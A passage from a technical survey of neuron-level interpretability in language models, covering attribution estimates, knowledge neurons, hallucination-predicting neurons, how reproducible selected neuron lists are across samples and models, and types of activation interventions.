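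A simple activity score can select units that the model uses, but a probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses the selected units. Accuracy also depends on the probe. In some cases, one probe was more accurate with a deliberately reversed ranking than another was with its own best ranking.

### Three ways to estimate an effect

To estimate effects, a researcher first chooses a number M that represents the behaviour in the model's output, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The gradient ∂M/∂z_j is the change in M per unit of neuron j's activation, for very small changes. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train networks, computes the gradients for all neurons in one backward pass. Researchers call the resulting estimate of a neuron's effect its attribution, A_j. The simplest version is activation times gradient:

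A_j = z_j × ∂M/∂z_j

This approximates how much M would fall if the neuron's activation were zero. Attribution patching uses the neuron's activation on a contrasting prompt, z′_j, in place of zero:

A_j = (z_j − z′_j) × ∂M/∂z_j

For example, the prompts could be "The parents" and "The parent", and M could be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If a neuron's activation is 3 on the first prompt and −1 on the second, and its gradient is 0.2, its attribution is 0.8. Replacing its activation on the first prompt with −1 should lower M by about 0.8. A neuron with an activation of 8 on both prompts has an attribution of zero, because the replacement would change nothing.

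Patching measures the same effects exactly, but it takes a separate run of the model for every neuron, which is 458,752 runs for each pair of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. Attribution patching needs only one run on each prompt and one backward pass.

Integrated gradients uses the average gradient between the two activations instead of the gradient at one point:

A_j = (z_j − z′_j) × average of ∂M/∂z_j between z′_j and z_j

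*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs. For images, the starting point could be an all-black picture. The inputs' attributions add up to the total change in the output. So if only one neuron's activation varies, its attribution equals the change in M, apart from the error of averaging over a limited number of points.

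All three estimates depend on the choice of M. In a grammar test, the two verb forms are an obvious choice. But a refusal can begin in many ways, and a false answer can take almost any form. The researcher has to choose a few tokens to represent the behaviour and may miss neurons that affect it in other ways.

### When the gradient misleads

Activation times gradient and attribution patching assume that the gradient stays constant as the activation changes. Suppose M is the probability of the right answer, and the right answer's logit exceeds that of its only rival by 2z − 2, where z is the activation of one neuron. When z is 4, this lead is 6 and the probability is 0.998. The probability can hardly rise further, so the gradient is only about 0.005, and activation times gradient gives 0.02. But setting z to 0 changes the lead to −2 and the probability to 0.12, so the true drop is 0.88. Integrated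 gradients with 20 points gives 0.86. If M is the lead instead, the gradient is 2 everywhere and activation times gradient is exact, which is a good reason to use logit differences instead of probabilities.

Even then, later layers can make the response curved. For a change of size δ in one neuron's activation, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as

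error = ½ δ² × ∂²M/∂z_j² + a remainder

The first term is larger when δ is small. They found that this curvature came mainly from the later layers and was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with the curvature of the component's own activation function.

They also compared estimated and measured effects for the five components with the largest effects in each test, mainly attention heads. The average error was 7% to 44% of the range of measured effects on tasks involving names or years, and 42% to 69% on recalling facts. The problem seems smaller for neurons. Correcting for curvature reduced the error by only 2% to 7% for neuron activations, which Zhang and Wang take as a sign that the neurons' effects are already close to linear.

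Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested neurons in Gemma-2-9B. They replaced estimates with exact measurements, starting with the largest estimates, until the total error fell to 1% of the total effect. This took 32 measurements per layer for subject-verb agreement and 5,664, or about 40% of the layer's neurons, for completing factual statements. Because many errors on the same prompt have the same sign, they could also estimate a typical error from a small sample and subtract it from the remaining estimates. With 256 measurements per layer, this reduced the error on factual statements to 1.2%.

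A neuron's effects can also cancel out. If a neuron raises the answer's logit by 1.00 per unit through one later component and lowers it by 0.98 through another, its gradient is only 0.02. A slight error in either part could hide the neuron's importance or reverse the sign of its estimate. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues propose switching off randomly chosen parts of the backward pass so that the effects no longer cancel. Scoring neurons one at a time can also miss pairs in which each neuron makes up for the loss of the other, as *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports for some facts.

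### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients to look for neurons linked to individual facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They gave BERT sentences with the answer left blank, using about nine wordings per fact, and set M to the probability of the right word. For each wording, they kept neurons whose attribution was more than a fifth of the highest. To remove neurons that respond to the grammar of a particular sentence, they then kept only those shared by most of the wordings, adjusting the required share until an average of two to five neurons remained per fact.

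Most of the selected neurons were in the top layers. Their activations helped detect the fact in web text. The average activation was 0.49 on passages that mentioned both the subject and the hidden answer, compared with 0.02 on passages that mentioned only the subject.

The 29% drop from zeroing these neurons is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dai and colleagues selected the neurons for nearly the same effect they later measured. Integrated gradients, when it starts from zero, estimates how much the probability falls when a neuron is set to zero.

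They also tried to replace one answer with another by subtracting the old answer's token vector from the write vectors of about four neurons and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. In another experiment, they tried to erase a whole type of fact by setting the write vectors of 20 neurons to zero. For birthplaces, this roughly doubled perplexity on those facts, from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other facts rose by only 1.1%.

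The edits support the claim that these neurons can control the answer, but they do not show that the old answer was stored in them. Adding a large multiple of the new answer's vector makes any active neuron promote that answer, whatever it did before. The random neurons may have failed because they were barely active. Active neurons from the same layers would have been a fairer comparison.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. It found one neuron in BERT linked to "this" and "that" and another linked to "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. But it made "scattered" less likely too, and that word can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", though it appears more often with plurals. The neuron therefore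 seemed to reflect which words tend to occur together, not just a rule of grammar.

The edits often failed to change the model's choice, and in the grammar tests they reversed at most 5.2% of the predictions. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests on two larger models, in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases. They also tested ROME, a method that edits a weight matrix instead of individual neurons. After one such edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns", which do not amount to knowledge.

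Part of this disagreement is about what counts as knowledge. Finding grammar neurons with the same method is a weak objection by itself, since a model could store facts and grammar in similar ways. The low success rates are a stronger objection, because they suggest that most of the decision depends on other parts of the model. In the toothache example, the edit fails when a synonym appears, so it changed the model's response to a phrase rather than its output about dentists in general.

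### A hundred neurons for a verb

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues used attribution to select larger groups of neurons and tested how much of a behaviour each group could account for. They gave Llama-3.1-8B unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with the first noun. They measured M, the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others.

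Integrated gradients needed ten backward passes and gave noisy estimates. RelP worked better and needed only one. It computes gradients as if the attention weights, the rescaling factors and part of the activation function were constants, which makes the model's response linear around the current input.

To test a group of neurons, Arora and colleagues left its activations unchanged and set all the other neurons to their average activations. They then computed

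faithfulness = (M_group − M_none) / (M_full − M_none)

M_full is the value of M for the intact model, and M_none is its value when every neuron is set to its average. If M_full is 5, M_none is 1, and M is 4.8 when only the group is left unchanged, the faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. They also ran the opposite test, setting only the group to its averages, where the ideal score is 0.

With attention working normally, about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

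The finding that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features relied on RelP, since neurons did somewhat worse with integrated gradients. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the entries of the block's output vector h instead of the activations z. Groups chosen from h had to be about 100 times larger than groups chosen from z, probably because each activation has its own nonlinear step, while each entry of h mixes the contributions of all the neurons in the block.

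Arora and colleagues then studied the two-step task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. For a question about Dallas, attribution identified 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama. The researchers used automated descriptions to sort 23 of them into six groups, including one for Texas and one they called "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

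They also took the neuron with the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, and multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 such questions. Changing the factor could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for instance from Austin to Texas. The neuron strongly affects which kind of answer the model gives, but it does not seem to store any particular capital's name, since it had this effect for many states.

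### Adding refusal through different sets

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, July 2026) directly compares methods for scoring rows of the model's weight matrices, including those used in attention. Each neuron has one row in W_gate and one in W_up, and setting either row to zero fixes the neuron's activation at zero. Rows of the other matrices do not correspond to neurons.

In five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, they zeroed the rows with the lowest scores and measured how well the model still predicted ordinary text. A good score should give low values to rows that the model can do without. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of rows zeroed:

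| Score | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Weight size × input activity | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 139,874 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 |
| Combined ranking of the last two | 66 |

RelP is based on layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards one layer at a time, dividing the output score among the units that contributed to it. Attribution also did far better than activity or weight size in the other four models. However, even a perplexity of 66 means serious damage, since perplexities of 40 to 52 went along with a collapse in general ability in another experiment by the same researchers.

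Ranking by average activation gave almost the same order from 8 texts as from 128 (rank correlation 0.994, compared with 0.913 for relevance propagation). A highly reproducible ranking can therefore still be a poor guide to which parts of the model matter.

Eswar and colleagues next used attribution to make instruction-tuned models refuse more harmful requests. They set M to the average logit of tokens that begin a refusal minus the average logit of tokens that begin a compliant answer. They then zeroed the rows that pushed towards compliance more on harmful requests than on matched harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate rose to between 82% and 95% for requests involving hate or crime, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. Zeroing random rows, with the same number from each layer, gave no comparable increase, and selecting rows by average activation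 did not add refusal.

The edits had side effects. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The hate and crime edits also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 22 to 34 percentage points.

Zeroing the rows selected by either relevance propagation or integrated gradients could make the model refuse, but the two methods selected mostly different rows. The Jaccard overlap between their top 1% of rows was only 3% to 6%, which means two sets of 1,000 rows would share roughly 60 to 110. Either result supports the claim that zeroing the selected rows can control refusal, but the existence of two largely different sets counts against the claim that refusal is located in either one. The selected rows had also been promoting compliance, so zeroing them does not show where the model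 computes a refusal.

### When activity is enough

An activation score is enough for a monitor, which only needs to detect the behaviour. Choosing neurons by attribution could even produce a worse detector of false answers. For example, a neuron that adds 1.0 to the chosen answer's logit on every question has a large effect, but that effect is the same whether the answer is true or false.

A researcher who wants to change a behaviour needs to estimate how neurons affect the output. Difference in means can help narrow the search, and attribution can rank the remaining candidates, preferably with a logit difference as M. The researcher can then measure the actual effects of the highest-ranked neurons. These measurements matter most for factual recall, where the estimates have been least accurate.

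## Checking whether the same neurons are found again in new samples, subjects and models

Every selection method described so far returns a list of neurons, whether or not those neurons have a special link to the behaviour. Researchers can test the result on new data by applying the trained detector to new examples, with its neurons and weights fixed, or by repeating the whole search and comparing the lists. These two tests can give different results. In the invented model, a second search returned another five of the forty French neurons, but the first five still worked as a detector.

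A detection claim needs only a detector that keeps working. A localisation claim also needs a search that keeps returning the same neurons.

### Measuring overlap

The usual measure is again the Jaccard overlap:

J = shared ÷ (size of A + size of B − shared)

Cavus and colleagues compared H-neurons selected on two sets of questions in Gemma 3 4B. The two lists had 10 and 8 neurons and shared 4, an overlap of 4/(10 + 8 − 4), or 0.286. The model has 348,160 neurons, so two random lists of these sizes would share 10 × 8/348,160 neurons on average, or about 0.0002. The probability of sharing four or more by chance is about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The overlap is therefore far above chance, but it is still low, since six of the ten neurons on the longer list are missing from the shorter one.

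The chance figure holds only if the search was equally likely to pick any neuron. If only 3,000 neurons varied enough to be useful to a probe, random lists would share about 0.03 neurons on average, which is still far below four. Beating chance is therefore an easy test, and a better comparison is the overlap between two searches on the same kind of data.

A difference in list length also limits Jaccard overlap. A list of 10 neurons and a list of 4 can score at most 0.4, even if the longer list contains every neuron in the shorter one.

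### Five checks on H-neurons

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues repeated the search for H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They used three of the original question sets, TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical) and NQ-Open, and again kept only the questions that a model got right or wrong all ten times. The probes' AUROC on held-out answers ranged from 0.61 to 0.97:

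| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.811 (9 neurons) | 0.974 (8) | 0.628 (4) |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.735 (4) | 0.955 (7) | 0.612 (2) |

Cavus and colleagues consider these results stronger than Gao and colleagues' original results on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the two sets of figures are on different scales. Cavus and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from their AUROC, whereas Gao and colleagues measured the gain in accuracy over random neurons.

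The labels are also rougher than Gao's. A program looked for the reference answer inside the model's reply, so a correct reply in different words counted as incorrect. This may matter most in biomedicine, where the same thing often has several names. Refusals also counted as incorrect, so a question the model declined to answer all ten times would be labelled "hallucinated", although the model had invented nothing.

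Cavus and colleagues then proposed five checks for any claim of this kind. Three of them apply to a single set of questions, and these are the results for Gemma:

| Check | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 (in size) to an unselected one | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Mean Jaccard overlap between searches on resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
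| Selected neurons that an L2 probe also ranks at the top | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

The TriviaQA column comes from a repeat run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine. All nine results miss the thresholds, although the BioASQ overlap of 0.69 is very close. Cavus and colleagues describe the thresholds as rules of thumb.

The first row adds up to 19 of the 22 selected neurons. At a correlation of 0.7, a linear prediction from one neuron explains 49% of the variation in the other, so the partners are not copies, although the closest reached 0.97. Part of the correlation may come from the measure, because the CETT values of all neurons in a layer tend to rise together when the block's output vector is short. It would help to know how many randomly chosen neurons also have a partner above 0.7.

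Cavus and colleagues repeated the search five times on bootstrap samples. Each bootstrap sample is the same size as the original data but drawn with replacement, so some examples are repeated and about 37% are missing. Two lists of ten neurons with an overlap near 0.47 share six or seven neurons. Some change between lists is expected because any two samples share only about 40% of the original examples.

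Correlated neurons would also explain the disagreement with the L2 probe. When L1 selects one neuron arbitrarily from a correlated group, that neuron can rank much lower under L2, which spreads the weight across the group.

### Different neurons, working detectors

Another of the five checks compares the lists from different datasets and models, with an overlap near zero as the warning sign. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one (an overlap of 0.077), and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. No neuron appeared on all three lists. Cavus and colleagues also applied each trained detector to the other datasets, with these AUROCs:

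| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

All six transfers did better than guessing. The detector trained on NQ-Open reached 0.809 on BioASQ, although the searches on the two datasets found no neurons in common. Different neurons must therefore carry some of the same information about false answers, which supports the detection claim but weakens the localisation claim.

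The detector trained and tested on NQ-Open scored 0.702 in this table but 0.628 in the earlier run, so small differences between cells mean little.

A detector with a good AUROC may still not be usable as a monitor. Cavus and colleagues also measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on true answers and on false ones. The BioASQ detector scored 0.502 on TriviaQA and 0.500 on NQ-Open, no better than guessing. It ranked the answers somewhat correctly, but its cutoff was in the wrong place. Someone using it on new kinds of questions would have to collect labelled answers to reset the cutoff.

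A few neurons did recur. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 appeared on Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ lists and on MedGemma's BioASQ list. Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a target for further tests but do not claim that it encodes hallucination, since it could be one of a group of correlated neurons.

### Suppressing the neurons made answers less accurate

The remaining check compares an intervention on the selected neurons with the same intervention on random neurons from the same layers. Cavus and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by 0 or 2 while the models answered 500 held-out questions, and repeated this with five random seeds. The figures below are the share of correct answers.

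| Model and questions | Unchanged | Suppressed | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

If these neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy. Instead, accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 2.4 percentage points, or about 12 questions in 500. Suppressing the random control neurons lowered it by 1.4 points, so the two results differ by only about five questions.

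Cavus and colleagues report a statistically significant effect beyond the random baseline, but their test compared the suppressed model with the unchanged one, not with the random control. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the 0.9-point drop from suppressing the selected ones. Differences of this size may be mostly noise.

Doubling the activations also lowered accuracy in both models, as expected if any disturbance does slight damage. Alternatively, neurons that are most active when the model is uncertain might help it produce the best answer it can. Their activity would then predict false answers even though the neurons make such answers less common. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether suppression also harmed other abilities, so their results fit either explanation.

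Vaddi and Vaddi found an even smaller effect in a similar experiment on three other models. Zeroing the selected neurons raised the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

### Small changes that produce a new list

A search can return different neurons even when the subject stays the same. Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each of their L1 probes with five random seeds and found an average Jaccard overlap of 0.467 (range 0.351 to 0.640). Two lists of equal length with that overlap would share 64% of their neurons. They take this as evidence that the signal is genuine, and the overlap is far above chance, but about a third of the list can still change from one seed to another.

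The selected neurons can also change with the prompt. When Vaddi and Vaddi asked the models to reason step by step before answering trivia questions, the number of selected neurons fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron-Mini-4B and rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini. Even if each model's longer list contained every neuron in its shorter one, the overlap would be only about 0.42. Some of this change may come from the penalty, because Vaddi and Vaddi chose its strength separately for each search.

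Vankadaru and colleagues compared the 50 most predictive neurons at two token positions, one in the prompt and one at the start of the answer. In four models answering medical questions, the overlap was between 0.004 and 0.032, compared with 0.001 to 0.004 for random lists. Even at the same layer and position, the 50 best neurons by CETT and the 50 best by a simpler activation measure shared only one to four neurons, although the two measures detected false answers almost equally well.

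The overall pattern of activity was much more stable. Vankadaru and colleagues measured it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether examples that produce similar activity in one set of neurons also do so in another. A value of 1 means the similarities match perfectly, even if the individual neurons do not. For sets of 500 neurons, CKA between the two token positions was 0.86 to 0.95.

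These high values may largely reflect one dominant direction, which accounted for 48% to 77% of the variation in activity. That direction alone detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79, close to the 0.77 to 0.86 of the best probes. The direction can therefore stay stable while the list of top neurons changes, because many neurons contribute to it and small differences determine which rank highest.

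Searches for language neurons have a related problem. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), Kargaran, Liu and colleagues applied the entropy score LAPE to eleven programming languages and English. They describe the method as "highly dependent" on its two thresholds. They also had difficulty finding language-specific neurons for C# and Java, whose representations closely resemble those of several other programming languages.

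### Detectors that fail in other subjects

In April 2026, Vaddi and Vaddi reported much poorer transfer than Cavus and colleagues later found. They trained L1 probes on six subjects in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested every probe on every subject. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the other five.

| Subject | Task | Same subject | Other subjects |
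|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Free-form answer | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Law | Choice of five options | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Finance | Three-way sentiment label | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| School science | Choice of four options | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| Moral judgement | Two-way label | 0.846 | 0.575 |
| Flaws in computer code | Two-way label | 0.585 | 0.507 |

The gap appeared in every model, from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different sets of hallucination neurons.

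Their experiment does not establish this, because they measured how well the detectors transferred, not how many neurons the lists shared. A detector consists of neurons and weights, and it can fail on a new subject because the weights no longer fit. Some of their results suggest this. In Phi-3.5-mini, a detector trained on law scored 0.256 on moral judgement, and would score 0.744 if its scores were reversed. The neurons on the law list therefore carried information about moral errors, but with the opposite sign. This result is based on 192 test examples, so a fluke of that size is very unlikely. Other results in the study are based on as few as 26 examples and are less reliable.

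Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons may help with one task and interfere with another. A simpler explanation is that, in a task with two labels, a model may give one label too often, and a probe can then find errors just by detecting which label the model gave.

Suppose a model calls 100 actions unacceptable and is wrong about 60 of them, and calls another 100 acceptable and is wrong about 10. A neuron that is active only when the model answers "unacceptable" would detect these errors with an AUROC of about 0.77. In a task where the model overuses the positive label instead, the AUROC of such a neuron would fall below 0.5. The neuron would not be specifically linked to hallucination in either case.

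### Subject or answer format

Vaddi and Vaddi's results do not necessarily conflict with those of Cavus and colleagues, whose three datasets all consist of short factual questions with free-form answers, so the detectors were never tested on a new kind of task. In Vaddi and Vaddi's study, the subject, task and answer format usually changed together, and any wrong answer counted as a "hallucination", including a wrong sentiment label.

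In Vaddi and Vaddi's study, the detectors transferred best between law and science, averaging 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions. In Mistral-7B, the scores reached 0.873 and 0.845. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects depend on structured reasoning. But these were also the only two multiple-choice tests among the six, so the detectors may have picked up something about how the model chooses between options.

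Vankadaru and colleagues tested detectors on four medical datasets. Two contain multiple-choice exam questions, and the other two come from PubMedQA, which asks yes-or-no questions about research papers. Averaged over four models, the detectors scored 0.77 on the dataset they were trained on, 0.67 on the other dataset of the same type, and 0.55 on datasets of the other type. The last figure is about as low as Vaddi and Vaddi's average across subjects, even though all four datasets were medical.

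The exam questions and PubMedQA differ in content as well as format, and these detectors used a whole layer instead of a short list of neurons. Still, the comparison suggests that a detector can fail even when the subject stays the same. Results also depended on the model. Llama's detectors averaged 0.80 on the other dataset of the same type, while PMC-LLaMA's averaged 0.52, barely above guessing.

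A researcher could settle the question by giving one model the same law and science questions in two formats, with and without answer options, and labelling all the answers by the same rule. If a law detector failed, the cause would be the subject if it failed on science questions in the same format, and the format if it failed on the same law questions in the other format.

The researcher could then keep the law neurons but retrain their weights on science. If the retrained detector worked clearly better than one using the same number of random neurons, the law neurons would carry the relevant information, and only their relation to the errors would have changed. Finally, the researcher could run a new search on science. Its overlap with the law list should be compared with the overlap between two searches on law, which might be only about 0.47. Cavus and colleagues found an overlap of 0.286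 between TriviaQA and BioASQ, which is moderate given that repeated searches within those datasets reached 0.47 and 0.69.

### Finding the same neuron in another model

Lists of neurons can be compared by index only within one model or between models derived from the same checkpoint. Swapping neurons 5 and 9 in a layer, along with their gate, up and write vectors, leaves the block's output unchanged because that output is a sum over neurons. The order of the neurons is therefore arbitrary, and neuron 5 in one model has no connection with neuron 5 in a model trained from a different random initialization.

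Researchers instead match neurons by their activity. They run both models on the same text and compute the Pearson correlation between the activations of neuron i in one model and neuron j in the other:

r_ij = average of (z_i − mean of z_i)(z_j − mean of z_j) ÷ (standard deviation of z_i × standard deviation of z_j)

A well-known early application to language models is by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, using 100 million tokens of text. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match for a neuron may look good by luck. They therefore also mixed the neurons of each layer at random and looked for the best match among the mixtures:

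excess_i = average over the other models of (best r with a real neuron − best r with a random mixture)

A neuron whose best matches average 0.75 with real neurons and 0.20 with mixtures has an excess of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, another small model.

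Universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to a single letter of the alphabet, to a comma in the previous token, or to places in Canada. They activated rarely but strongly. Many had near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 neurons that responded to the token at the start of a text.

The threshold of 0.5 has no theoretical basis, and the number of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) studied five GPT-2 small models at several points in training. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons counted as universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5, and 2.4% at 0.6.

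They also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. The second result is surprising because the others made up about 94% of all neurons. It is also hard to reconcile with inneratom-ai's finding that even the largest Gemma 3 model needs about a fifth of its neurons at every token, and it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

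### Matches in larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to models of up to 30 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. If neuron A1 is most similar to B7, but B7 is more similar to A2, then A1 and B7 do not match. This rule needs no threshold, but it can accept a pair with a fairly low correlation if neither neuron has a better partner. It can also miss near-duplicates, because if A1 and A2 are almost identical, only one of them can match B7.

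The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the number of neurons in both models therefore gives about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many matches, so larger models have more matched neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. Untrained networks gave only a few matches and showed no such trend, which suggests that the matches come from training rather than from the method.

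Matched neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest did not. In one test, Dravid and colleagues used a single Pythia-6.9B neuron with a match in OPT to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. It reached an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of selected items that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript items that are selected.) Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match scored 0.09, compared with 0.06 for random selection. This was one chosen example, but it suggests that looking for matches in other models could help find neurons with a clear function.

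Single entries of the residual stream recur much less clearly. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 models on 627 sentences. They paired each entry in one model with the best-correlated entry in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27, compared with 0.25 after they rotated the axes at random, which preserves all distances between sentences. For two copies of one model with different seeds, it was 0.30.

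The original axes did better in every pair of models, so they are not completely arbitrary, but the gain of 0.02 is very small. There is more reason to expect neurons to keep an individual identity, because the activation function is applied to each one separately.

None of these studies selected neurons for a behaviour such as hallucination, but their results affect how to interpret studies that do. Gao and colleagues found H-neurons in all six models they examined. Their method therefore returns a predictive list in each model, but the six lists may not contain corresponding neurons. At the rates found for GPT-2, a random list of ten neurons would contain on average fewer than one with a close counterpart in another model. H-neurons could have counterparts more often if their functions are unusually clear.

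To check whether a search finds the same neurons in two models, a researcher would run it separately in each, match all the neurons across the models by activity, and count the matched pairs in which both neurons were selected. Suppose each search returns ten neurons. Six of those from the first model have a counterpart in the second, and three of these counterparts are on the second list. Half of the six neurons that could have recurred did so, but the Jaccard overlap between the two lists is only 3/17, or 0.18.

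### The same model at different stages of training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not the order of its neurons, so researchers can directly compare the lists of neurons found before and after it. Gao and colleagues' H-neuron probes also worked in base models, but this tested detectors that had already been trained rather than searching the base models for the neurons again.

Cavus and colleagues searched separately in Gemma and its medical version, MedGemma. The neurons selected on TriviaQA in Gemma and on BioASQ in MedGemma had three in common, a Jaccard overlap of 0.231. An overlap this large would almost never occur by chance, but the comparison changed both the model and the questions. Within Gemma, changing the questions from TriviaQA to BioASQ reduced the overlap to 0.286, so the medical training may have made little further difference. The lists are so short that one more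 or one fewer shared neuron would noticeably change the overlap.

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, separated the two kinds of change for language neurons. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics in ten languages before and after alignment training, which rewarded answers that agreed with the model's English answers. They divided the neurons into those specific to one language, those shared by several, and general ones active in all ten. They then measured what percentage of each group stayed the same.

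| Change | Specific to one language | Shared by several |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | 95.6% | 92.1% |
| A different set of mathematics problems | 80.7% | 92.3% |

For neurons specific to one language, using a new set of problems changed the list more than training the model did. If the lists were equally long, the 80.7% match between problem sets corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about 0.68, just below the threshold of 0.7 that Cavus and colleagues suggest. The 95.6% match before and after training corresponds to 0.92. The training was light, with 1,000 steps and a low learning rate, so these figures may not hold for heavier training.

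The small changes had a consistent direction. After training on Chinese and German, these two languages lost an average of 37 specific neurons each and gained 232 shared ones. The languages left out of the training changed almost as much, losing an average of 36 and gaining 205. The model's average accuracy over all ten languages rose from 57.8% to 63.6%, and its accuracy in Swahili, which was also left out, rose from 50.4% to 59.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the new shared neurons contributed to the improvement in the languages left out. The counts are consistent with this but do not show it, since the training could have caused both changes separately.

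Much larger changes can happen during pre-training. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) followed BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, and scored how well each neuron detected concepts in each language. The scores for the same concept in two languages agreed only weakly early in training, but much more closely by step 400,000. In the GPT-2 models that Nandan and colleagues studied, more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. The share was above 90% in the last two layers and lower in the middle of the network, so a list of neurons from an early checkpoint is most likely to be out of date in the middle layers.

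## Intervening on the neurons and choosing the controls

Neurons that predict a behaviour, and that new searches find again, may still have no effect on it. Researchers test for an effect by changing the neurons' activations, but the result depends on which values they set and what they compare the intervention with.

### Five ways to change an activation

| Intervention | New activation | What it tests |
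|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | Whether the output depends on the neuron contributing anything at all |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over a set of texts | Whether the output depends on how the activation varies around that average |
| Resampling | The neuron's activation on another input | Whether the output depends on the value for this particular input |
| Patching | The neuron's activation on a chosen source input | Whether a known difference between two inputs affects the output through this neuron |
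| Scaling | The current activation times a factor α | How the output responds to a weaker or stronger contribution |

A neuron's activation on a given input is its average activation plus its deviation from that average. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out for attention heads.

This can reverse the ranking of two neurons. Suppose a model is naming the capital of France, and each unit of either neuron's activation adds 0.4 to the lead of "Paris" over "Stockholm", measured in logits. A steady neuron has an activation of 2.6 on this question, 2.4 on the same question about Sweden, and 2.5 on average. A varying neuron has activations of 1 and −1, with an average of 0. The interventions change the lead as follows:

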